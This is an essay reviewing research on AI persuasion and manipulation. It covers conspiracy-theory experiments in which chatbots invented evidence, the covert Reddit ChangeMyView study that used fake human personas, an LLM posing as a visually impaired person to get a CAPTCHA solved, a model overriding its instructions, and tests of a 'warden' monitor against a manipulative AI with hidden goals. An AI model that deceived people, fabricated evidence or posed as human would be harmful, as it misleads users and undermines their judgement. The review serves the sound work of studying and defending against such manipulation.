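In the largest field test, replies tailored by an LLM did not significantly reduce hate speech and may have made it worse. In *Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech* (2024), Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel describe an experiment with 2,664 users of Twitter, now X, who had posted hateful content. Some received a reply that an LLM had written for their post, some received a fixed message, and some received nothing. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of posting hate speech. The fixed warning significantly reduced hate speech.

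This seems at odds with the success of tailored arguments against conspiracy theories. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, even found that conversations with AI improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. The setting may explain the difference. Those participants had agreed to a private conversation, while people who get a public reply from a stranger have an audience to perform for. The Twitter experiment also used models that are now out of date. It measured only what the people who wrote the posts did next, so it doesn't show whether the replies reassured the people under attack or influenced other readers.

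### Finding common ground

An argument generator can also look for a position that people on both sides would accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and reasoned discussion can lead to agreement.

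Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the first model revises it.

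A statement of this kind about rescue boats might read, "Europe should rescue people who are in danger at sea, share the cost fairly between countries and do more to prevent the crossings." This made-up example includes something each side cares about. A statement that took the middle position, such as rescuing half as many people, would satisfy neither side.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and they rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements took account of minority criticisms while respecting the majority view. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the public.

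A preference of 56 per cent is only slightly better than an even split. The human mediators were also ordinary participants assigned to write for their group, not professionals. This is a fair comparison for most groups, because they can't afford a professional mediator and would otherwise have a volunteer or nobody. But the study does not show that the machine could replace a skilled mediator.

The machine also does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that rescue boats are illegal, a statement that repeats this error may win easily. A group can also agree on a statement that leaves a disagreement unresolved. The sentence about rescue boats does not define a fair share, and the two sides would probably argue about that next.

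### A cheap advocate

Good advocacy is expensive. A large charity can pay people to write its appeals and a company has lawyers to answer complaints, but a village food bank or a tenant with a damp flat usually has neither. People who would otherwise send a clumsy letter, or none, can use an LLM to turn a list of grievances into an orderly letter that quotes the relevant rule and addresses the landlord's likely reply.

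Consumer complaints provide some evidence that LLMs help people argue their case. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed more than a million complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to a government agency between 2015 and 2024. Many more complaints showed signs of LLM writing after the release of ChatGPT, and people who used an LLM were more likely to obtain compensation or another remedy. These people might also have been better organised or more persistent, but controlled experiments supported the explanation that the LLM made complaints clearer and more persuasive.

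The best evidence that automatic arguments can help charities is the experiment in which an AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers did. However, the donations went to Save the Children, a famous organisation that donors already trust. A small charity might gain less, because a better appeal does not make it better known.

Large organisations can use the same tools, so a small one may write better letters and still get the same share of the money. If every complaint is well written, companies may stop treating good writing as a sign of a serious case. Invented sources are a more immediate danger. A lawyer can check that a precedent exists before citing it to a judge, but the people who most need a cheap advocate are the least able to spot a fake one.

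### Which uses need persuasion

Advocacy is the clearest case for a persuasive system. A tenant's letter should be true, but it does not have to present the landlord's side, because the landlord can do that and someone else may decide between them. The same goes for charity appeals, although donors seldom hear a case against giving.

Tools for search, teaching and mediation need to be clear and fair, and making them more persuasive could make them worse. A search engine fails if it makes one side's case more attractive. A writing tutor that persuades students to adopt a particular opinion teaches them the wrong thing, and a persuasive mediation tool could lead people to agree with it rather than with each other.

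Correcting false beliefs means changing people's minds, but *Just the Facts* suggests that an AI can do this without aiming to persuade and keep most of the effect, as long as it still presents the evidence. A balanced answer cannot give both sides equal space, because giving the claim that the moon landing was staged as much space as the claim that it was real would mislead people about the evidence.

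It is less clear whether automatic arguments help against hate speech. A fixed warning, which is barely an argument, reduced hate speech where tailored replies failed, so a more persuasive generator may not be what is needed. For a charity's staff, an accurate draft that they can correct and send under their own name may be more useful than a system that argues with strangers on its own.

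## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A system that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can also talk them into one, sometimes with arguments that look similar. Whether either conversation is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not agreed on. They usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice.

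### What counts as manipulation

The simplest account of manipulation, which equates it with deception, leaves out guilt trips that work on feelings without a single false statement. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello both false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. Even this account seems too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and emotional blackmail also seem manipulative, though they need not trick anyone.

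The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason also fails as a definition. Read literally, it covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, it is too broad, since it would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. If hiding how the message came about is enough, any AI-written text without a label is manipulative, however sound its reasoning. Some manipulators also hide nothing, such as a teenager who nags for a new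 phone and makes both the aim and the method plain.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition allows for such cases, because it counts influence as manipulative if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, such as a parent's limited patience. The drawback of joining two accounts with "or" is that nobody has explained what they have in common.

Many of these accounts also depend on what the manipulator intends, which is a problem when a machine writes the argument. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) drops the requirement of intent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) focuses mainly on assistants that covertly undermine users' reasoning in ways likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference. Roughly, a manipulator chooses whatever method works and does not care whether it gives the other person good reasons. This describes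 some systems well. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a reward model picked each reply for its predicted effect on opinion, whether or not it was true.

### Sorting influence by its mechanism

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas in its definition of manipulation. Under this definition, AI-generated text is manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do, works by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to make their decisions less free or less sound. The manipulation does not have to be hidden or intended.

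El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. If an AI gives someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful even though nothing was wrong with the process. Manipulating the same person into a healthy diet would be a harmful process because it interferes with the person's ability to decide. They concentrate on process partly because outcomes are hard for developers to foresee. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

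They then rank six mechanisms by how likely each is to harm the process:

- **Higher risk:** deception and lack of transparency, and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, threats and gaslighting (making people doubt their own grasp of reality).
- **Intermediate risk:** seeming human, building trust and rapport, and altering the way choices appear, which includes cherry-picking facts.
- **Lower risk:** personalisation.

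Personalisation ranks low because choosing good reasons to suit a person does not weaken their judgement. Telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car is helpful if it is true. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for example by directing fearmongering at someone prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is not an exact science. It is based on reasoning about autonomy, not measurements of harm.

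### Four test cases

The accounts give different verdicts on four kinds of argument that an AI can easily produce.

| Case | Deception | Bypassing reason | Exploiting weakness | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided argument | If it implies that nothing is missing | No | Not usually | If the reader expects the whole picture |
| Flood of claims nobody can check | If some are false | If people count the claims instead of weighing them | Arguably | No |
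| Appeal fitted to a person's fears | If it exaggerates the danger | If fear crowds out thought | Yes | If the person does not know about the fitting |
| AI posing as a human | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

Suppose a chatbot argues for rescue boats using true statements but leaves out evidence that the boats encourage crossings. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that omissions like this can be manipulative even if the speaker is honest and the conclusion is correct. In Breakey's example, Anna argues for abortion rights and withholds facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob. Breakey thinks she wrongs him because he wants to judge all the evidence he would consider relevant and has not agreed to let her filter it.

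Breakey makes exceptions for speakers who run out of time and for those whose listeners expect one side. People know that lawyers and salespeople are advocates, so they can look elsewhere for the other side. By this test, a tenant's one-sided letter to a landlord is not manipulative, but the same selection of facts could be if it came from a chatbot that the user took for a neutral adviser. One of Breakey's conditions is that the speaker sincerely believes the conclusion. This hardly fits an LLM with an assigned stance, so it makes more sense to apply the condition to whoever assigned the stance.

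The hardest case is an AI that makes a large number of claims quickly. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI made more than two fact-checkable claims a minute, faster than anyone can check them. If the number of claims itself persuades listeners, the AI benefits from a mental shortcut, but the experiments do not show whether this happens. El-Sayed and colleagues do not include volume among their mechanisms, but they do describe arguing in technical terms the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same reasoning seems to apply to claims that arrive too fast to assess.

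An appeal to fear can be reasonable. Suppose a chatbot learns that a gun owner is anxious about burglary and argues that background checks would delay a purchase. If it describes the delay and the risk accurately, the appeal is not manipulative on Noggle's account. If it presents one terrible burglary as a trend, the fear becomes excessive and the appeal manipulative. Now suppose every statement is accurate, but a campaign sends the message only to people whom a personality test has marked as easily frightened. The message is still not manipulative on Noggle's account. It is manipulative on an account based on exploiting weakness, and that account seems more accurate.

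An AI that poses as a human deceives people about who is speaking, even if all its arguments are sound. The deception may not make the AI more persuasive. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested on tuition fees was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a person or an AI. Sometimes, though, people are persuaded because of the false identity. El-Sayed and colleagues mention an LLM that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight.

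### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In a 2026 study of AI that promotes conspiracies, Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI can mislead as well as it informs. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. About nine in ten of these theories were false. An LLM then argued for or against the participant's theory.

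The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.55 | −10.98 |

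OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and it moved people about as far towards the theory when arguing for it as away from it when arguing against it. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour after a conversation in which GPT-4o cited fabricated evidence.

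In the first two experiments, participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. They could not check the evidence during the conversation, and false claims may seem more informative when they are surprising and the facts are already familiar.

The truth had one advantage that does not appear in the averages. With the unsafeguarded model, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against the theory moved 40 points or more towards disbelief, while only 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it moved as far towards belief. The other experiments showed the same pattern. It was evidently easier to make people somewhat more suspicious than to convince them completely.

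#### What the accuracy instruction did

Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two-thirds and left arguments against it about as effective as before. Two things happened. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not make the case for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, it did argue for the theory, but with only 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

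0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

This is close to the measured 4.55. Weaker arguments therefore account for somewhat more of the drop than changes of side do.

The number of concrete, checkable claims stayed at about 12 per conversation. The true ones were presumably worse evidence for a false conclusion. This qualifies the finding from the 2025 political experiments that false claims persuade no better than true ones. Most political opinions can be supported with facts, but few facts support a theory about mind-controlling aircraft, so being allowed to invent evidence helps a persuader more when arguing for the theory.

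The effect was still 4.55 points, although only 5.9 per cent of the model's checkable claims for the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8 per cent without the instruction. The model could stress a suspicious detail, leave out the context or place two true facts side by side so that they seemed connected. This is worse than a one-sided case for rescue boats, because the conclusion is usually false as well.

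#### Corrections and newer models

After the conversation, everyone who had heard a case for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. Among those who had talked with standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points lower than before the conversation. The person who had become 99 per cent sure about aircraft trails dropped to 10 per cent. These corrections came within minutes, from an AI that had read the whole conversation. Outside an experiment, a misled person might get a vague correction weeks later or none at all.

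The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested newer models from four developers and again allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of the claims each model made in support of the theories, between 40.7 per cent (Claude) and 88.6 per cent (Gemini) were false.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to promote one, and openly refused in 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Costello and colleagues describe this behaviour as an almost complete refusal, although the model complied in about a fifth of conversations.

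They also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of participants who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model generated them. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. But the posts were imaginary, and because the participants all started out unsure, the results may not apply to committed believers.

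### The secret experiment on ChangeMyView

Participants in Costello and colleagues' research agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI and got a correction. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on members of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, who had none of these protections.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes the method:

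1. The system randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.
2. LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament.
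3. A researcher reviewed the winner for harmful content, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

People who post on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The personalised replies earned one 18 per cent of the time, the generic replies 17 per cent and the forum-trained replies 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for comments by people. The researchers reported that their personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of regular commenters, and that no user had said they suspected the comments came from an AI.

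These rates need some caution. A delta can mean a small concession, and nobody checked whether the change of view lasted. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, which left 478. The comparison between generic and personalised replies is more reliable because the assignment was random. It shows almost no difference, so the secret profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, seems to have gained the researchers very little.

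The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the instructions prohibited false factual claims but allowed made-up personas. This distinction is odd because readers treat a self-described survivor's account of sexual violence as evidence, so making up the survivor also gives them false information.

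The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They defended the study, saying that the subject was important and that they could not have done it if they had told people. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and the insights important.

Critics rejected this reasoning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The moderators pointed out that they often help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell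 University, was concerned that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect that the other side is a machine.

Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then opened an investigation. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the university's statement that the researchers had decided not to publish.

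On most of the accounts above, the false identities made the ChangeMyView comments manipulative, even where the arguments were good. One possible defence is that people go to the forum to have their minds changed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) accepts that people can consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics. But the forum's members had agreed to hear from other people, under rules that excluded AI.

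### Evidence of use and evidence of effect

Unlike the Zurich researchers, who always planned to reveal what they had done, people who run propaganda or fraud do not plan to disclose their work. Much of what is known about them therefore comes from AI companies that catch customers using their models for these purposes.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its Claude models to run more than 100 invented political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to write comments and to determine when an account should like, share or ignore other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

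OpenAI's June 2025 report on malicious uses described a network, probably based in China, that replied to its own posts to imitate a discussion. Another operation, which OpenAI linked to a marketing company in the Philippines, produced large numbers of short comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that using AI did not generally get such operations more engagement.

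Criminals use the same tools. OpenAI's report also covered a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write messages in several languages offering high pay for trivial tasks such as liking posts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages to win the trust of their contacts. Such frauds depend much more on a false identity or a tempting offer than on argument.

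This is good evidence that people use AI to deceive others, but it is little help in judging whether the deception works. An account can reach thousands of readers without changing any opinions, and there is no control group to show what those readers would have thought otherwise. The effect of fraud is easier to define, because victims lose money. But an AI company sees the messages its model writes and seldom sees the payments, and a scammer might have earned just as much with a human translator. The reports also omit operations that nobody caught, which may have been more skilful.

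### Persuasion that nobody requested

People can also encounter persuasion when they have only asked for help. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for it in 6,000 simulated conversations about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations. One LLM played the user, and five others, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered with or without instructions to persuade. Another LLM checked the answers for 40 persuasive techniques.

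When models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 answers contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of popular human comments on the same questions. Many of these answers may be harmless, because the techniques include logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' answers, and encouragement. An explanation of why the sky is blue could easily count as a logical appeal, and chatbots should not have to avoid such explanations. The human comments relied more on negative emotions and personal stories, and some contained threats, which the models never used.

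When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, framing (presenting information from a chosen angle) became much more common. Invitations to reflect, which encourage people to think for themselves, fell from about 21 per cent of answers to 3.7 per cent. Without such instructions, the models used encouragement in 53.1 per cent of answers about mental health. Encouragement may comfort a distressed person, but it could also confirm a harmful belief. The study counted techniques and did not measure their effect on anyone.

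Some habits of style may persuade people too. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts from ChangeMyView. Nearly every reply contained an expression of trust such as the one in the title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed someone's view. Crowd workers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the mind of the post's author in 83 per cent of comparisons. But the models had been instructed to change the author's view, and the workers were guessing how someone else would react.

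El-Sayed and colleagues would class such phrases as rapport-building and assign them an intermediate risk. They argue that a show of sympathy from an AI always risks deceiving people, because an AI has no inner states. A polite phrase hardly deceives anyone who knows that a machine wrote it, but it might if it came from an account presented as a person's.

The best evidence on actual opinions is fairly reassuring. It comes from an experiment in which eight weeks of covert arguing about basic income hardly changed people's views. But the experiment covered only one issue, and a slight slant across every subject people ask about would be much harder to test.

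### Who decides what a model will argue

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it, but the companies behind popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users and decide how their models behave. Costello and colleagues conclude that most of these models would comply if their designers told them to mislead, and would probably succeed.

A company can influence a chatbot's users without lying to them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the most important political questions. Whatever the chatbot lists first can become the starting point for everything the user considers next. Every possible answer favours some concerns over others, so the company has this influence even if it tries not to use it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats the influence as manipulative when it is concealed and the company or its allies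 stand to gain.

Crude attempts at manipulation are easy to spot. In 2025, for example, Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. It is harder to notice when a model declines to make certain arguments or makes them badly, because each user sees only one answer and cannot tell how the model would have answered under different instructions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour shows the same power used for a good purpose. The model overrode its instructions and defended the truth about the moon landing and similar subjects, where few people would object. But some participants chose the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about. A model that treats this theory like the claim that the moon landing was faked takes a side in an open question. Somebody at a company has to decide which questions are open, and users rarely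 learn who decided or why.

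## Safeguards and their measured effects

A company can try to prevent manipulation by changing what its model writes. Other safeguards include warnings to people who read the arguments, laws, and company policies. Any of these may also prevent honest persuasion, and researchers have measured this effect less often than the effect on harmful persuasion.

### Refusals and instructions

The simplest safeguard within a model is refusal. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took claims from news articles, such as one about Saudi plans to cut oil production, and asked models for "a persuasive article that aligns with propaganda-style messaging". GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 complied. OpenAI made GPT-4o and three of the four models that refused. These models are all old now, but newer ones differ just as much.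 In 2026, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, while several competitors promoted them very effectively.

A request that mentions propaganda is also unusually easy to recognise. A request for a stirring opinion piece might produce much the same text, but a model that refused such requests would be useless to a newspaper columnist.

Developers can also give a model standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Jose and colleagues used these to tell GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detection program classified 99 per cent of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. However, an instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The results may differ because nobody in the conspiracy-theory conversations asked for inaccuracy,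 whereas the propaganda prompt asked for what the developer had forbidden. An instruction may therefore work in ordinary use but fail against a determined user.

### Training the rhetoric out of a model

Training changes the model itself, so a user cannot undo it by rewording a request as easily. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with pairs of articles that made the same claim, one as propaganda and one in plain language:

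1. They started with 553 propaganda articles and 447 other articles, which their detection program had sorted.
2. Llama wrote a plain version of each propaganda article and a propaganda version of each of the others.
3. They trained Llama to prefer the plain article in each pair.

The most effective method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), minimises *L* = *L*(imitation) + *λ* × *L*(preference). The imitation term teaches the model to write like the plain articles, and *λ* sets the weight of the preference term. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to an article, adjusted for length, the odds of that article are *p* / (1 − *p*). With *r* as the odds of the plain article divided by the odds of the propaganda, the preference term is

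*L*(preference) = −log(*r* / (1 + *r*))

The penalty is 0.69 when the model assigns both articles equal probability (*r* = 1) and falls to 0.11 when the odds favour the plain article nine to one. Training by imitation alone uses good examples without penalising the model for bad ones.

Jose and colleagues then asked each version of the model for propaganda on 250 new claims. They also counted uses of five rhetorical techniques: name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving, which plays on national or group feeling.

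| Training | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| Preference only (DPO) | 28% | 5.3 |
| Imitation only | 14% | 5.7 |
| Both (ORPO) | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people read 50 articles from the ORPO version. One judged that 49 were not propaganda and the other judged that all 50 were not, so the program's result is credible.

It is less clear that the training would make readers safer, because the study counted techniques and did not measure opinions. In the 2025 political experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. A calm article that leaves out every inconvenient fact uses none of the five techniques. The training may therefore remove the most obvious signs of propaganda but leave much of its persuasive effect.

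The trained model was tested only on requests for propaganda, so it is also uncertain whether it could still write honest but moving text, such as an appeal for earthquake victims. The program that counted propaganda techniques wrongly marked a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. If a developer used a program like this to decide what a model may write, the model's charity appeals would probably lose much of their emotional force.

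### A second model that warns the user

Another approach leaves the persuasive model unchanged and advises the user instead. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second LLM that reads the conversation and sends the user private notes when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block or rewrite the other model's messages or see that model's hidden reasoning.

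In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking with an AI: which candidate to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in and which folders to open to a coding assistant. In two of these, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two it gave honest help. Only some participants had a warden. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

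People made the choice the manipulative AI wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. Some would have chosen badly without any manipulation, so the AI did not cause all of these decisions. The warden helped most with the investment, where the AI's success rate fell by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the drop of 19 points could be due to chance.

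The warden's notes addressed specific statements and requests. When the AI said that a safer strategy meant "settling for a runner-up spot", the warden pointed out the use of guilt and peer pressure. When the coding assistant asked for access to the user's whole home directory, the warden explained that a website project did not need it.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often flagged fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some false alarms did little harm, because people who refused to open a folder usually offered the specific files instead.

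Whether a warden is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose all bad decisions are equally costly and a share *q* of conversations is manipulative. The warden then prevents more bad decisions than it causes if

35.0 × *q* > 8.6 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 0.20. Far fewer than one in five everyday chatbot conversations are likely to be manipulative, so a warden that was always on could do more harm than good. It makes more sense for conversations with a seller's chatbot, or where a mistake would be very expensive.

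Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which LLMs played the users. In the main simulation, wardens cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent but also lowered the honest AI's by 14.8 percentage points. Simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting human behaviour.

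A warden no more capable than the simulated user reduced the manipulator's success rate to 13.5 per cent, close to the 10.8 per cent achieved with a warden as capable as the manipulator. If this holds for people, a small warden on someone's own computer could offer useful protection and keep the conversation private. In another simulation, the manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it gave only a risk alert.

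These tasks had a better and a worse answer, but an argument about rescue boats has no correct one. A warden would therefore have to judge the method of persuasion alone, and philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins.

### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have adopted AI labels more readily than any other safeguard, but labelling a text as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (range of uncertainty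 −1.73 to 1.96). It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. These judgements don't show whether the labels affected how much people changed their opinions.

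Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in live conversation in their 2026 experiment with UK adults. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 13.1 points in this group and 12.6 points in the group without a label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label, because 98 to 99 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the label also made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31 per cent of the readers without a label thought an AI had written the message. Perhaps people reading about athletes' pay care more about the reasons than about who wrote them.

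#### Disclosing the intent

People were less persuaded when they learned what the AI was trying to do. A third group in the UK experiment saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. This group argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but did not leave sooner. The experiment does not show which part of the disclosure reduced the effect, though learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal would put many people on their guard.

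A general warning may be enough to weaken AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Their two experiments involved 3,208 Americans, and used GPT-4.1 on housing policy and Grok 4.5 on a range of political questions. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1 per cent (uncertainty range 36.8 to 59.5 per cent), a modest absolute reduction of about 2 points out of 100. In the Grok experiment, also telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

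The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. A greater concern is that it may weaken honest persuasion as much as dishonest persuasion. In the UK experiment, nearly all of the chatbot's claims counted as accurate, so the warning halved the effect of mostly true information. This may be reasonable, because true claims can still be one-sided.

Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on beneficial persuasion. The experiments in *Just the Facts* are somewhat reassuring, because the AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants knew it would try to change their minds. Warnings may matter less when nearly all the evidence is on one side, though the two sets of experiments differed in many other ways.

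Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to disclosures and stop noticing them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could soon ignore the warning, as people often ignore cookie notices.

### Sources and opposing arguments

Visible sources let people check an argument, but few can do so while keeping up with a fast chatbot. Sources are probably more useful to a journalist or opponent who examines the argument later. They can also give false reassurance, as DeepDebater's misused quotation from a diplomat showed.

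A chatbot could end any persuasive conversation with the opposing case, which people can use immediately. The best evidence that this works comes from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, where a rebuttal given afterwards more than undid the persuasion. A rebuttal would probably be weaker on a question such as whether to fund rescue boats, where it could not rely on exposing false evidence.

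### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation by banning the worst practices and requiring disclosure of AI use.

The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments did not suspend the existing prohibitions.

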